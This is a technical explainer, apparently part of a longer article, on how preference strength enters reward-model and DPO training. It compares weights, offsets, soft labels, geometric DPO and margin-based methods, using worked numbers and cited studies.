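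Wang and colleagues also argue that annotators make more mistakes about slight preferences than about strong ones, so giving slight preferences less weight should make training more robust to errors. This is plausible, but they had already filtered many doubtful pairs out of their dataset. For each pair, they kept the three most similar scores, discarded the pair if these spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded the average. They also discarded pairs whose average rounded to 0. Under these rules, a score of −1 can appear alongside a 1 but not a 2, and the average of any mixture of −1 and 1 rounds to 0. The three scores for each remaining pair therefore agree on which response is better, which leaves fewer errors for the weight to reduce.

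### Weights act early, offsets late

The force on the gap is 3σ(−Δ) with a weight of 3 and σ(3 − Δ) with an offset of 3.

| Reward gap Δ | No strength | Weight of 3 | Offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The weight triples the ordinary force at every gap, while the offset adds little at first and more as the gap widens. The two forces are equal at a gap of about 0.85. A weight therefore has most of its effect while the model is still learning which response is better, and an offset keeps acting long after that. The weight's influence also fades over long training.

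Wang and colleagues compare the values of the losses at several reward gaps. When the model gives the worse response in a "much better" pair a reward 3 higher than the better response, the loss is 9.1 with the weight and 6.0 with the offset. They count this in favor of the weight because it penalizes drastic errors more. The weight's advantage is larger when measured by the slope of the loss, which is what training responds to. The slope with the weight is almost three times the slope with the offset.

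At a gap of 1 in favor of the better response, the offset loss is 2.1 and the weighted loss is 0.9. Wang and colleagues worry that a loss as high as the offset's on a correct ranking could move the model away from that ranking. The offset loss can't do this directly, because its gradient always acts to widen the gap. It could do so only indirectly, if widening the gap for one pair worsened the ranking of another.

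### From a strength label to a target probability

Apple used a soft label for the reward models behind its Apple Intelligence features. Its annotators chose among four strengths, and its report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), assigns a target probability p to each. The loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ),

and the force on the gap is p − σ(Δ). The target p acts like the share of annotators in a pair with many judgments, so the force is zero at

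Δ = log [p / (1 − p)].

Every pair therefore has a finite target gap, even with a single label.

| Label | Target p | Target gap | Force at Δ = 0 | Force at Δ = 2 | Force at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

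Evenly spaced probabilities produce unevenly spaced target gaps. Moving from "negligibly better" to "slightly better" adds 0.48 to the target gap, while moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21. Apple's report treats the probabilities as settings for the developer to choose and does not claim that they match how often people agree. It says this loss worked better than the offset loss from Llama 2, but gives no figures.

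At the start of training, when the gap is 0, a soft label acts like a weight. Its force, p − ½, is 2p − 1 times the ordinary force of ½. Apple's targets therefore act like weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so a "significantly better" pair has three times the influence of a "negligibly better" one. This justifies weights based on certainty, but only at a gap of 0. Once the gap moves away from 0, the soft label pulls it towards the pair's own target, while a weight keeps pushing it upwards.

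In DPO, the target gap limits how far the model shifts the odds between the two responses. With β at 0.1, the loss for a soft label of 0.75 is lowest when the odds of the preferred response have risen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. For a label of 0.95, the factor is 19¹⁰, or about six trillion.

Limiting the model's certainty can help even when there is little doubt about which response is preferred. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and used the average reward gap to measure preference strength. They then trained a new model on only the strongest tenth of the pairs. With ordinary labels, its training loss soon fell to zero while its validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Soft labels improved its performance. With a soft label, the loss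 cannot fall below a minimum (0.20 for a target of 0.95 and 0.56 for 0.75), so growing ever more certain does not keep reducing it. An offset improved performance only slightly on the same pairs, which already had large gaps.

Label smoothing, an older technique that *Secrets of RLHF* also describes, provides this benefit without strength labels. It gives every pair the same soft label, and so the same finite target gap. A fair test of graded soft labels would compare them with label smoothing as well as with ordinary labels.

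### When graded labels reduce error

Afsharrad and colleagues object that losses using strength as a weight or a soft label lack a model of how people assign strength labels. This objection is easier to answer for soft labels than for weights, because *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the soft-label loss is correct.

They convert each judgment into a number Z between 0 and 1. On a five-level scale, Z is 1 if the first response is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, and 0.25 or 0 if the second response is slightly better or better. Suppose that a share η of the population prefers the first response. The condition is that the average judgment of each pair equals this share:

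E[Z] = η.

When the only values are 0 and 1, this is the usual assumption that each annotator is drawn at random from the population. Liu and colleagues compare it to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The soft-label loss is linear in Z, so its average over annotators depends only on the average of Z. Every scale that meets the condition therefore leads to the same reward model if the data are unlimited. The scales differ in how much the labels vary when data are limited. For each scale, the table gives one set of judgments that meets the condition when 80% of people prefer the first response.

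| Scale | Judgments | Average of Z | Variance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 80% "better", 20% "worse" | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Three levels | 60% "better", 40% "same" | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 20% "better", 80% "slightly better" | 0.8 | 0.01 |

With these judgments, one five-level label estimates the share as precisely as 16 binary labels.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A developer could turn a graded label into a binary one by tossing a coin that comes up "better" with probability Z. The toss adds noise but no information, and averaging the binary loss over many tosses recovers the graded loss. They use this to show that the complexity with graded labels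 is never higher than with binary ones. The result covers reward models and DPO but does not quantify the improvement.

Their experiments measure the benefit of graded labels using simulated judgments. The researchers took a preference probability for each pair from a strong reward model and used it to generate judgments on scales of two, three and five levels. They then trained small reward models on each version. On a separate benchmark, a one-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% accuracy with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, all four versions were within about half a point of each other. The simulated judgments meet the condition by construction, so the experiments show the benefit of graded labels if the condition holds but don't test whether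 it holds for people.

Liu and colleagues also argue that soft labels are simpler than Rao and Kupper's tie model, which needs a threshold and would need more thresholds for a longer scale. They say their method adds no such settings. But the value assigned to "slightly better" is also a setting. They use 0.75 in their proposed guidelines and 0.8 in their experiments.

### Two versions of DPO with soft labels

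Putting the implicit reward gap into the soft-label loss gives a method called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Furuta and colleagues, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), argue that it is too cautious and propose a different use of p. They replace the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. The preferred response gets a weight of p in its own average and the other gets 1 − p, with the roles reversed for the losing side. Most of the terms cancel, and the loss becomes

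−log σ((2p − 1)Δ).

In geometric DPO (GDPO), the force on the gap Δ is (2p − 1)σ(−(2p − 1)Δ), where p is the soft label. A tie (p = 0.5) therefore has no effect on training, whereas cDPO pulls the gap of a tie to zero.

| Soft label | Method | Force at Δ = 0 | Force at Δ = 2 | Force at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | cDPO | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.95 | GDPO | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
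| 0.75 | cDPO | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| 0.75 | GDPO | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | cDPO | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 0.55 | GDPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The methods start with identical gradients and then diverge. GDPO has no finite target for the gap, so it doesn't use p as a target probability. Multiplying the gap by 2p − 1 is equivalent to dividing it by a noise scale, which would be 2 for a label of 0.75. Furuta and colleagues present the factor as a way to reduce the influence of uncertain pairs, but these pairs also lose influence more slowly as the gap grows. Beyond a gap of about 1.8, a pair with a label of 0.75 has a larger gradient than a pair whose label is certain.

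The same choice arises for IPO, whose loss sets a target of one half for every implicit reward gap. The conservative version changes the target to p − ½, so a label of p = 0.75 gives a target of 0.25. The geometric version keeps the target at one half and multiplies the loss by (2p − 1)², so the label acts as a weight.

For soft labels, Furuta and colleagues used the probability that a language model, PaLM 2-L, gave to each response being the better one. In their tests, cDPO was the best of the DPO versions at predicting preferences but the worst at writing responses. On a dataset of everyday plans, its answers beat GPT-4's in 36% of comparisons, compared with 66% for DPO and 72% for GDPO. PaLM 2-L also judged these comparisons.

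Their explanation is that predicting preferences and generating text are different goals. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 actions, where reward rises steadily from one action to the next. One of the two most common groups of actions in the data has a low reward. After training with cDPO, a low-reward action was still the most probable, so a model that always picks its most probable output would choose badly. DPO and GDPO moved the probability to high-reward actions.

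The preferences in the example came from a Bradley–Terry model, so cDPO learned roughly the correct rewards, and its result does not reveal a flaw in soft labels. The final probabilities were computed from these rewards with β = 1, which heavily penalizes leaving the reference distribution. A smaller β would have moved the cDPO model further towards the high-reward actions. DPO and GDPO moved further towards them by exaggerating the reward gaps. Something similar may explain part of the result with real text, because a target gap limits how far cDPO can move the model at any given β. The choice of β also matters for GDPO, which worked best in the planning task at β = 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The larger value compensates for the shrinking effect of the factor 2p − 1.

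### If "slightly better" is not a 75% judgment

Liu and colleagues recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This changes the annotators' task from reporting their own preferences to estimating a shared quantity, as the visitors who guessed the weight of the ox did. In the five-level example above, nobody chooses the second response, so the 20% of people who prefer it would have to set their own preference aside and report what most others think.

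If annotators report their own preferences instead, soft labels count disagreement twice. Suppose that 80% of annotators call the first response slightly better and 20% call the second slightly better. The average of Z is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, not 0.8. In general, if everyone chooses a label with target p in their preferred direction, the average is

E[Z] = ½ + (2p − 1)(η − ½),

which is always closer to one half than η is. The table shows the effect for p = 0.75.

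| Share preferring the first response, η | Average soft label | Fitted gap | Gap implied by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 1.07 | 4.60 |

The ranking stays the same, but the gaps shrink, and the largest shrink most. A smaller β could compensate for a uniform reduction, but not for this uneven one. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, "slightly better" can describe both near-unanimous judgments, as in the last row, and even splits. A value of 0.75 could therefore be right on average across a dataset but wrong for most of its pairs, and Liu and colleagues' condition has to hold for each pair.

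More data will not remove this error. Suppose 90% of people prefer a response, and every annotator follows the proposed guidelines but underestimates the agreement at 75%. The soft label is then off by 0.15 however many annotators take part. Binary labels vary more, but their average converges on the true share. With four annotators, the standard error of that average is already down to 0.15, and it keeps falling as more annotators are added.

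Soft labels compare more favorably when each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to fit every label. If people split evenly on a pair, the correct gap is 0. A soft label of 0.75 is inaccurate for that pair, but it leads to a gap of only 1.10, whereas an ordinary label would push the gap towards infinity.

Apple's target gaps may be too large. A reward model that reached them would assign the preferred response a probability of 95% on pairs with the strongest label and 65% on pairs with the weakest. On held-out pairs with the strongest and weakest labels, the Llama 2 reward model without offsets was right only 79.1% and 54.5% of the time. These figures measure a model's accuracy on another company's data, not agreement among people, and a better model would score higher.

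A developer can test the condition by having many annotators label each of a few hundred pairs. For each pair, the average soft label should match the share of annotators who prefer the first response. If the averages are consistently closer to one half than the shares, the annotators are reporting their own preferences, and the votes already contain the uncertainty that the soft labels were meant to add.

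## What each objective converges to

When many annotators judge the same pair, conflicting labels push the reward gap in opposite directions, and the gap converges to the value where their gradients cancel. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so there is no conflicting label to limit the gap, and under several objectives it grows until training stops.

### Many judgments of one pair

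Suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and everyone uses the same strength label. Under the ordinary loss, the gap in favor of A converges to log 3, or 1.10. A weight w multiplies the gradients from both groups of annotators equally, so the gap still converges to 1.10.

An offset m moves the balance point. Each label for A now pushes with a force of σ(m − Δ), and each label for B pulls with σ(m + Δ), so the forces balance when

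0.75 σ(m − Δ) = 0.25 σ(m + Δ).

For any share η of annotators who prefer A, with k = η/(1 − η), the solution is

Δ = log { [(k − 1)e^m + √((k − 1)²e^(2m) + 4k)] / 2 }.

Applying an offset in both directions favors the majority. When 75% of labels prefer A, an offset of 1 raises the gap between A and B at convergence from 1.10 to 1.78. Without the offset, at a gap of 1.10, each label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.25 and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.75, so the two groups of labels balance. The offset raises the first force to 0.48 but the second only to 0.89, because no force can exceed 1.

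| Share preferring A | Gap with no offset | Offset of 1 | Offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 |

With an offset of 3, a 60% majority produces a gap that would correspond to 91% agreement in the Bradley–Terry model.

A weight does change the result when no set of rewards fits all the judgments. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the ordinary loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, where each pair counts in proportion to how often it is compared in the data. If some set of rewards reproduces every true probability, minimizing the loss recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, it makes the average divergence as small as possible,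 and putting more weight on one pair moves the model's probability for that pair closer to the true one.

For example, suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. Fitted alone, each pair would have a gap of 1.10, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so all three can't be 1.10. If the data compare the pairs equally often, minimizing the ordinary loss gives gaps of 0.76 between A and B, 0.76 between B and C, and 1.51 between A and C. Giving the comparison of A with C a weight of 3 changes these gaps to 0.64, 0.64 and 1.28.

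### Four annotators, five answers

Now suppose three annotators say A is slightly better and one says B is much better. The left side of each equation below is the total force towards A, and the right side is the total force towards B. The last column shows what the gap would be if the dissenter had called B only slightly better.

| Objective | Balance of forces | Gap in favor of A | Gap with a mild dissenter |
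|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3σ(−Δ) = σ(Δ) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 3σ(−Δ) = 3σ(Δ) | 0 | 1.10 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 3[0.75 − σ(Δ)] = σ(Δ) − 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Offsets of 1 and 3 | 3σ(1 − Δ) = σ(3 + Δ) | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| Ordinal likelihood, thresholds at 0, ±1 and ±2 | 3[σ(−Δ) + σ(1 − Δ) − 1] = σ(2 + Δ) | −0.13 | 0.26 |

The constants are illustrative, and other choices can change the winner. A leads by 0.41 with weights of 1 and 2, but B leads by 1.20 with weights of 1 and 10. Doubling the thresholds of the ordinal likelihood turns B's lead of 0.13 into a lead of 0.15 for A. With soft labels, A stays ahead whenever the target for "slightly better" is above two thirds.

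Offsets of zero or more can never reverse this majority. At a gap of 0, the three labels for A push the gap up with a combined force of at least 1.5, while the label for B pulls it down with a force of less than 1, however large its offset. Strengthening the dissent from "slightly better" to "much better" reduces the gap by only 0.08, to 1.71, which is still larger than the 1.10 that results from ignoring strength. This result is hard to defend if the dissenter is the only one who noticed a dangerous mistake in A.

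The problem comes from treating the offset as a minimum for the gap. If the same numbers were targets in a squared loss like IPO's, the gap would converge to their average, (1 + 1 + 1 − 3)/4 = 0. The ordinal likelihood also limits how far the mild labels can raise the gap. At a gap of 0, their combined gradient toward a larger gap is 0.69, while the dissenter's gradient in the opposite direction is 0.88.

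Weights and the ordinal likelihood give one annotator a lot of influence, which helps if that annotator is observant and hurts if they are careless. For example, one mistaken click on "much better" with a weight of 3 cancels three careful judgments with a weight of 1.

### One label per pair

Of the five objectives in the table above, only soft labels and the ordinal likelihood can set a finite target for the gap of a pair with one label, and the ordinal likelihood sets none for "much better". Under the other objectives, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, if the model can rank every training pair correctly. In a linear reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, doubling all the weights doubles every gap.

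The gaps grow without limit, but their ratios can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study linear models trained with the logistic loss on data that some setting of the parameters classifies perfectly. They prove that gradient descent drives the parameters towards the maximum-margin direction. For preference pairs, this direction maximizes the smallest gap for a given overall size of the parameters. The max-margin method of Taskar and colleagues would find the same direction if it required an equal gap for every pair.

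The proof relies on the shape of the loss at large gaps, where the force on a pair is close to e^(−Δ). A pair with a gap of 10 has less than a hundredth of the force of a pair with a gap of 5. As the parameters grow, these differences become more extreme, until only the pairs with the smallest gaps affect the updates. Further training widens those gaps relative to the others.

This happens very slowly. After t steps, the training loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction is typically proportional to 1/log t. Halving the distance reached after a thousand steps would take about a million steps.

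Meanwhile, the loss on held-out data can rise. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier whose validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while its validation loss more than doubled. They conclude that developers should watch the error rather than the loss, because growing parameters can raise the loss even as the model improves. That advice suits classifiers but not reward models, where the size of the gaps between rewards matters. In reinforcement learning, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

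### Why weights and offsets fade

Consider a pair that shares no parameters with any other. With very small steps and suitable units of time, its gap grows at a rate equal to the force on it. Late in training, this gives the following approximate gaps at time t:

- log t with the ordinary loss
- log t + log w with a weight of w
- log t + m with an offset of m
- (log t + 2 log k)/k with a factor of k, which multiplies the gap inside the logistic function to give the loss −log σ(kΔ).

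A weight or an offset adds a constant to the gap, while a factor changes how fast the gap grows. The table shows exact solutions for a gap that starts at 0.

| Time t | Ordinary loss | Weight of 3 | Offset of 3 | Factor of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 34.9 |

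At the end of training, the loss with the offset is ahead of the ordinary loss by 3 units of reward, or only 22%. A weight of 3 has exactly the same effect as training on the pair for three times as long. This agrees with *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), which found that weights affect the speed of convergence in linear models on separable data.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the fading in real networks. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to this share. The effect also faded when they used the Adam optimizer and when they deliberately mislabeled 5%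 of the training images. A later project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached similar conclusions.

They also found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights. How much a weight of 3 matters therefore depends on the penalty, which has nothing to do with annotators. Removing examples had a lasting effect that reweighting did not undo, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples are present and not on how often they appear. Discarding weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, may therefore affect a long training run more than giving them a low weight.

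### Factors instead of offsets

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine all three changes in a single loss. In the notation used here, it is

−w log σ(kΔ − m).

They consider linear models on separable data and minimize the loss under a limit on the size of the parameters. As the limit rises, the solution approaches a maximum-margin solution in which each class's required gap is proportional to 1/k. The weight w and the offset m do not affect this solution. The researchers extend the result to groups of examples, and the strength categories in a preference dataset could serve as groups. A designer who wants "much better" pairs to have three times the required gap of "slightly better" pairs should therefore give them a k one third as large.

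In the limit, geometric DPO would therefore have the awkward property of requiring larger gaps for weaker preferences, because it multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. This factor is 0.5 for a label of 0.75 and 0.9 for a label of 0.95, so the weaker preference would require a gap 1.8 times as large. The limit also removes the difference between the two ways that Khorasani and colleagues combine an offset with a noise scale q. Both divide the gap by q, so both require gaps proportional to q, whatever the offsets.

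Factors have the opposite effect at the start of training. When the gap is 0, the force on a pair is k/2, the same as with a weight of k. A small factor therefore slows the pair down at first, even though it eventually produces a large gap, as the last column of the table above shows. Kini and colleagues recommend adding an offset to compensate.

Their experiments support the combination but give less clear evidence about factors alone. One experiment used a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset whose largest class has 100 times as many training images as its smallest. The other used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which some combinations of bird and background are rare.

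| Loss | CIFAR-10, accuracy on balanced data | Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| Offsets | 80.8% | 70.1% |
| Factors | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Both | 80.8% | 76.7% |

On CIFAR-10, offsets alone did as well as the combination, although the theory predicts that offsets lose their effect. The theory describes a limit, and these networks trained for a finite time. The researchers also tuned the constants for CIFAR-10 on the evaluation images, but did not tune them for Waterbirds.

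### How much of this applies to DPO

DPO matches the theory's starting point exactly, because every gap is 0 at the first step. Separability is also plausible when the model has billions of parameters and each pair has one label.

Linearity is more doubtful. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate each gap as linear in the change in the model's parameters, which is reasonable while the change is small. Assuming separability as well, they prove that DPO tends to the maximum-margin direction. They caution that the approximation may not hold throughout training for a large model. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, describes an extension of the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. DPO's implicit reward lacks this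 property because it compares the trained model with a fixed reference.

The limit can also depend on the optimizer. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data but did not reach the maximum-margin solution that gradient descent approaches. The exact limit for DPO with an adaptive optimizer is therefore uncertain, although Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of importance weights fade under Adam.

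The largest difference is the length of training. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically train for three or four epochs on this task, but with the most extreme weights, the model's predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. A short DPO run therefore probably ends while weights and offsets still have a substantial effect.

Sasaki and Sato measured how quickly training concentrates on a few pairs. For each of 1,000 pairs, they added up the force σ(−Δ) over DPO training, then calculated the share of the total force that fell on the tenth of pairs with the highest sums. If the force were spread evenly, that share would be 10%.

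| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

After one pass, all pairs had contributed about equally. After three, a tenth of the pairs had supplied about half the total force. This concentration fits the theory but does not prove that the models were near the maximum-margin solution, because any hard-to-fit pair keeps a large force for longer. It does suggest that the second and third passes are very different from the first.

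The effect of a weight or an offset therefore depends on the length of training as well as on its value. Wang and colleagues found that one epoch was best for their reward models, while Afsharrad and colleagues trained theirs for eight, so the same weights could have quite different effects in the two settings.

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, DPO ranks all the training pairs correctly within a finite time, and that their gaps are then within a constant factor of one another. Ordinary DPO can therefore give strong and weak preferences gaps of broadly similar size even after finite training.

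### Margins and accuracy on new pairs

Recent work also relates margins to performance on pairs outside the training data. Pukdee and colleagues use "margin" for the true reward gap. Their argument starts from the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. For a model class that contains the true reward function, they derive a lower bound on accuracy that holds with high probability:

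accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ k) − D · C / (k²λ).

This holds for every positive k. D is a constant. C measures the complexity of the model class and shrinks as the dataset grows. The connectivity λ is high when any two reward functions that disagree about the test responses must also disagree about the training comparisons. If all the true gaps were half as large, C/λ would have to be a quarter as large to give the same bound.

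In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues changed the true rewards to make the smallest gaps between them as large as possible without changing the ranking. The model then learned the ranking more accurately, especially from small samples. This does not show that offsets help, because the simulation changed how the labels were generated, whereas an offset changes only the loss.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the UltraFeedback dataset, with labels from a stronger reward model.

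| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The researchers see this as evidence that both large gaps and good connectivity matter. The evidence is thin because it covers only four datasets, and the most accurate model was trained on data from the same source as the test. The gaps in the table are also learned gaps, not the true gaps in the theorem, and they can grow simply because training continues.

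Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give a bound that does involve offsets. It covers linear reward models in which each of n pairs has its own positive offset mᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

L/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

L is the average training loss with the offsets included, Λ limits the size of the model's parameters, and R limits how much the features of two responses can differ. Larger offsets reduce the middle term but increase L, so raising them indefinitely doesn't keep lowering the bound. Small offsets contribute most to the sum. Of three pairs with offsets of 1, 2 and 3, the first accounts for 73% of it. The bound doesn't cover the offset of 0 that Llama 2 used for its weakest label or the negative offsets that Amini and colleagues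 used for near-ties.

The bound is also not useful until the model's gaps comfortably exceed their offsets. If every gap equals its offset, L is log 2 and the first term is 1, the highest possible error rate. If every gap exceeds its offset by 2, the first term falls to 0.18. A model can achieve this by making all its rewards larger, but then Λ has to rise too. Doubling both the offsets and Λ leaves the middle term unchanged, so larger offsets tighten that term only if something keeps the parameters small.

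Chittepu and colleagues use the bound to interpret a version of DPO in which annotators compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. The method uses the current gap of the weaker pair as the offset for the stronger one. The bound favors a dataset with fewer weak preferences, and in their tests such a dataset led to better generated answers. They acknowledge that their method does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions and treat the result as an empirical finding that fits the intuition. One clear mismatch is that the theorem treats each offset as part of the data, while their offsets change as the model learns.

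## Strength estimated by a model

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so a developer who wants to use strength has to estimate it. The estimate can come from a judge (a language model that rates each response), from a reward model trained on earlier comparisons, or from the model in training, whose own reward gap Δ is available at every step. Amini and colleagues took most of their offsets from classifiers, and Furuta and colleagues took their soft labels from a language model.

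Below, s is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. A negative s means that the scorer's ranking is the opposite of the label's. The methods put s in different parts of the loss. Some emphasize pairs with a clear winner, while others emphasize close pairs or pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

### A target for the gap

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the score difference into a soft label:

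p = σ(k·s).

The target gap is then k·s, so the method asks for reward gaps proportional to the score differences. With k at 0.5, it pushes hardest on clear pairs:

| Score difference s | Soft label p | Target gap | Force at Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 0.49 |

When the constant k is 2.2, a difference of two points already gives a label of 0.99, so the method treats most differences as certain. Kim and colleagues chose k by validation accuracy, which is an odd criterion because accuracy depends only on the ranking, while k controls the size of the gaps.

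The training datasets were UltraFeedback and SHP. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. In SHP, the responses are replies to Reddit posts, and the scores come from readers' votes. The table gives the results of a 7-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Training data | Before preference training | DPO | With soft labels |
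|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The larger gain came from the votes. These are human judgments, but a reply's score also depends on how many people saw it. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher, the UltraFeedback version averaged 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for DPO. The comparison with DPO doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of label smoothing.

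### Offsets from the model's own gap

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, introduced γ-PO, which gives pairs with larger gaps larger offsets. For each batch, it chooses the offsets mᵢ that minimize

average of −log σ(Δᵢ − mᵢ) + τ · KL(shares of the total offset ‖ equal shares).

Lowering a pair's offset reduces the first term a lot if the pair's gap is small, but barely changes it if the gap is large. If the total offset stays constant, the minimization therefore moves offset from pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones, and the penalty limits how much it moves. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 0 and 4 and an offset of 1 each. The forces on them are 0.73 and 0.05. Moving half a unit of offset from the first pair to the second changes the forces to 0.62 and 0.08, so the force on the first pair is still larger, but by less.

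Sun and colleagues describe this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with more smoothing for ambiguous ones. But for pairs that the model ranks correctly, their formula changes the loss in the opposite direction from label smoothing. At a gap of 2, reducing the offset from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas smoothing the label would raise it.

Adding the method to SimPO improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, rose from 34.1% to 39.0% for one model and by 6.5 points for another. The average gain across all tests was 4.4%.

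Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, take the opposite view. They argue that training wastes effort on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and does too little for the rest. Their method also builds on SimPO. With μ for the average gap in the batch and d for its standard deviation, it computes

z = μ(μ − Δ) / d

and sets the offset to βe^z if z is positive and to 0 otherwise. If μ is positive, only pairs with below-average gaps get an offset. The table assumes that μ and d are both 1 and that β is 3, which worked best in their tests.

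| Reward gap Δ | Offset | Force without it | Force with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The offset switches on or off at the batch's average gap. Because the force on a pair can never exceed 1, the offset adds little to badly misranked pairs, where the force is already strong. It has its largest effect on pairs that the model ranks correctly by slightly less than the average gap. If the average gap were negative, the formula would instead apply the offset to pairs above the average.

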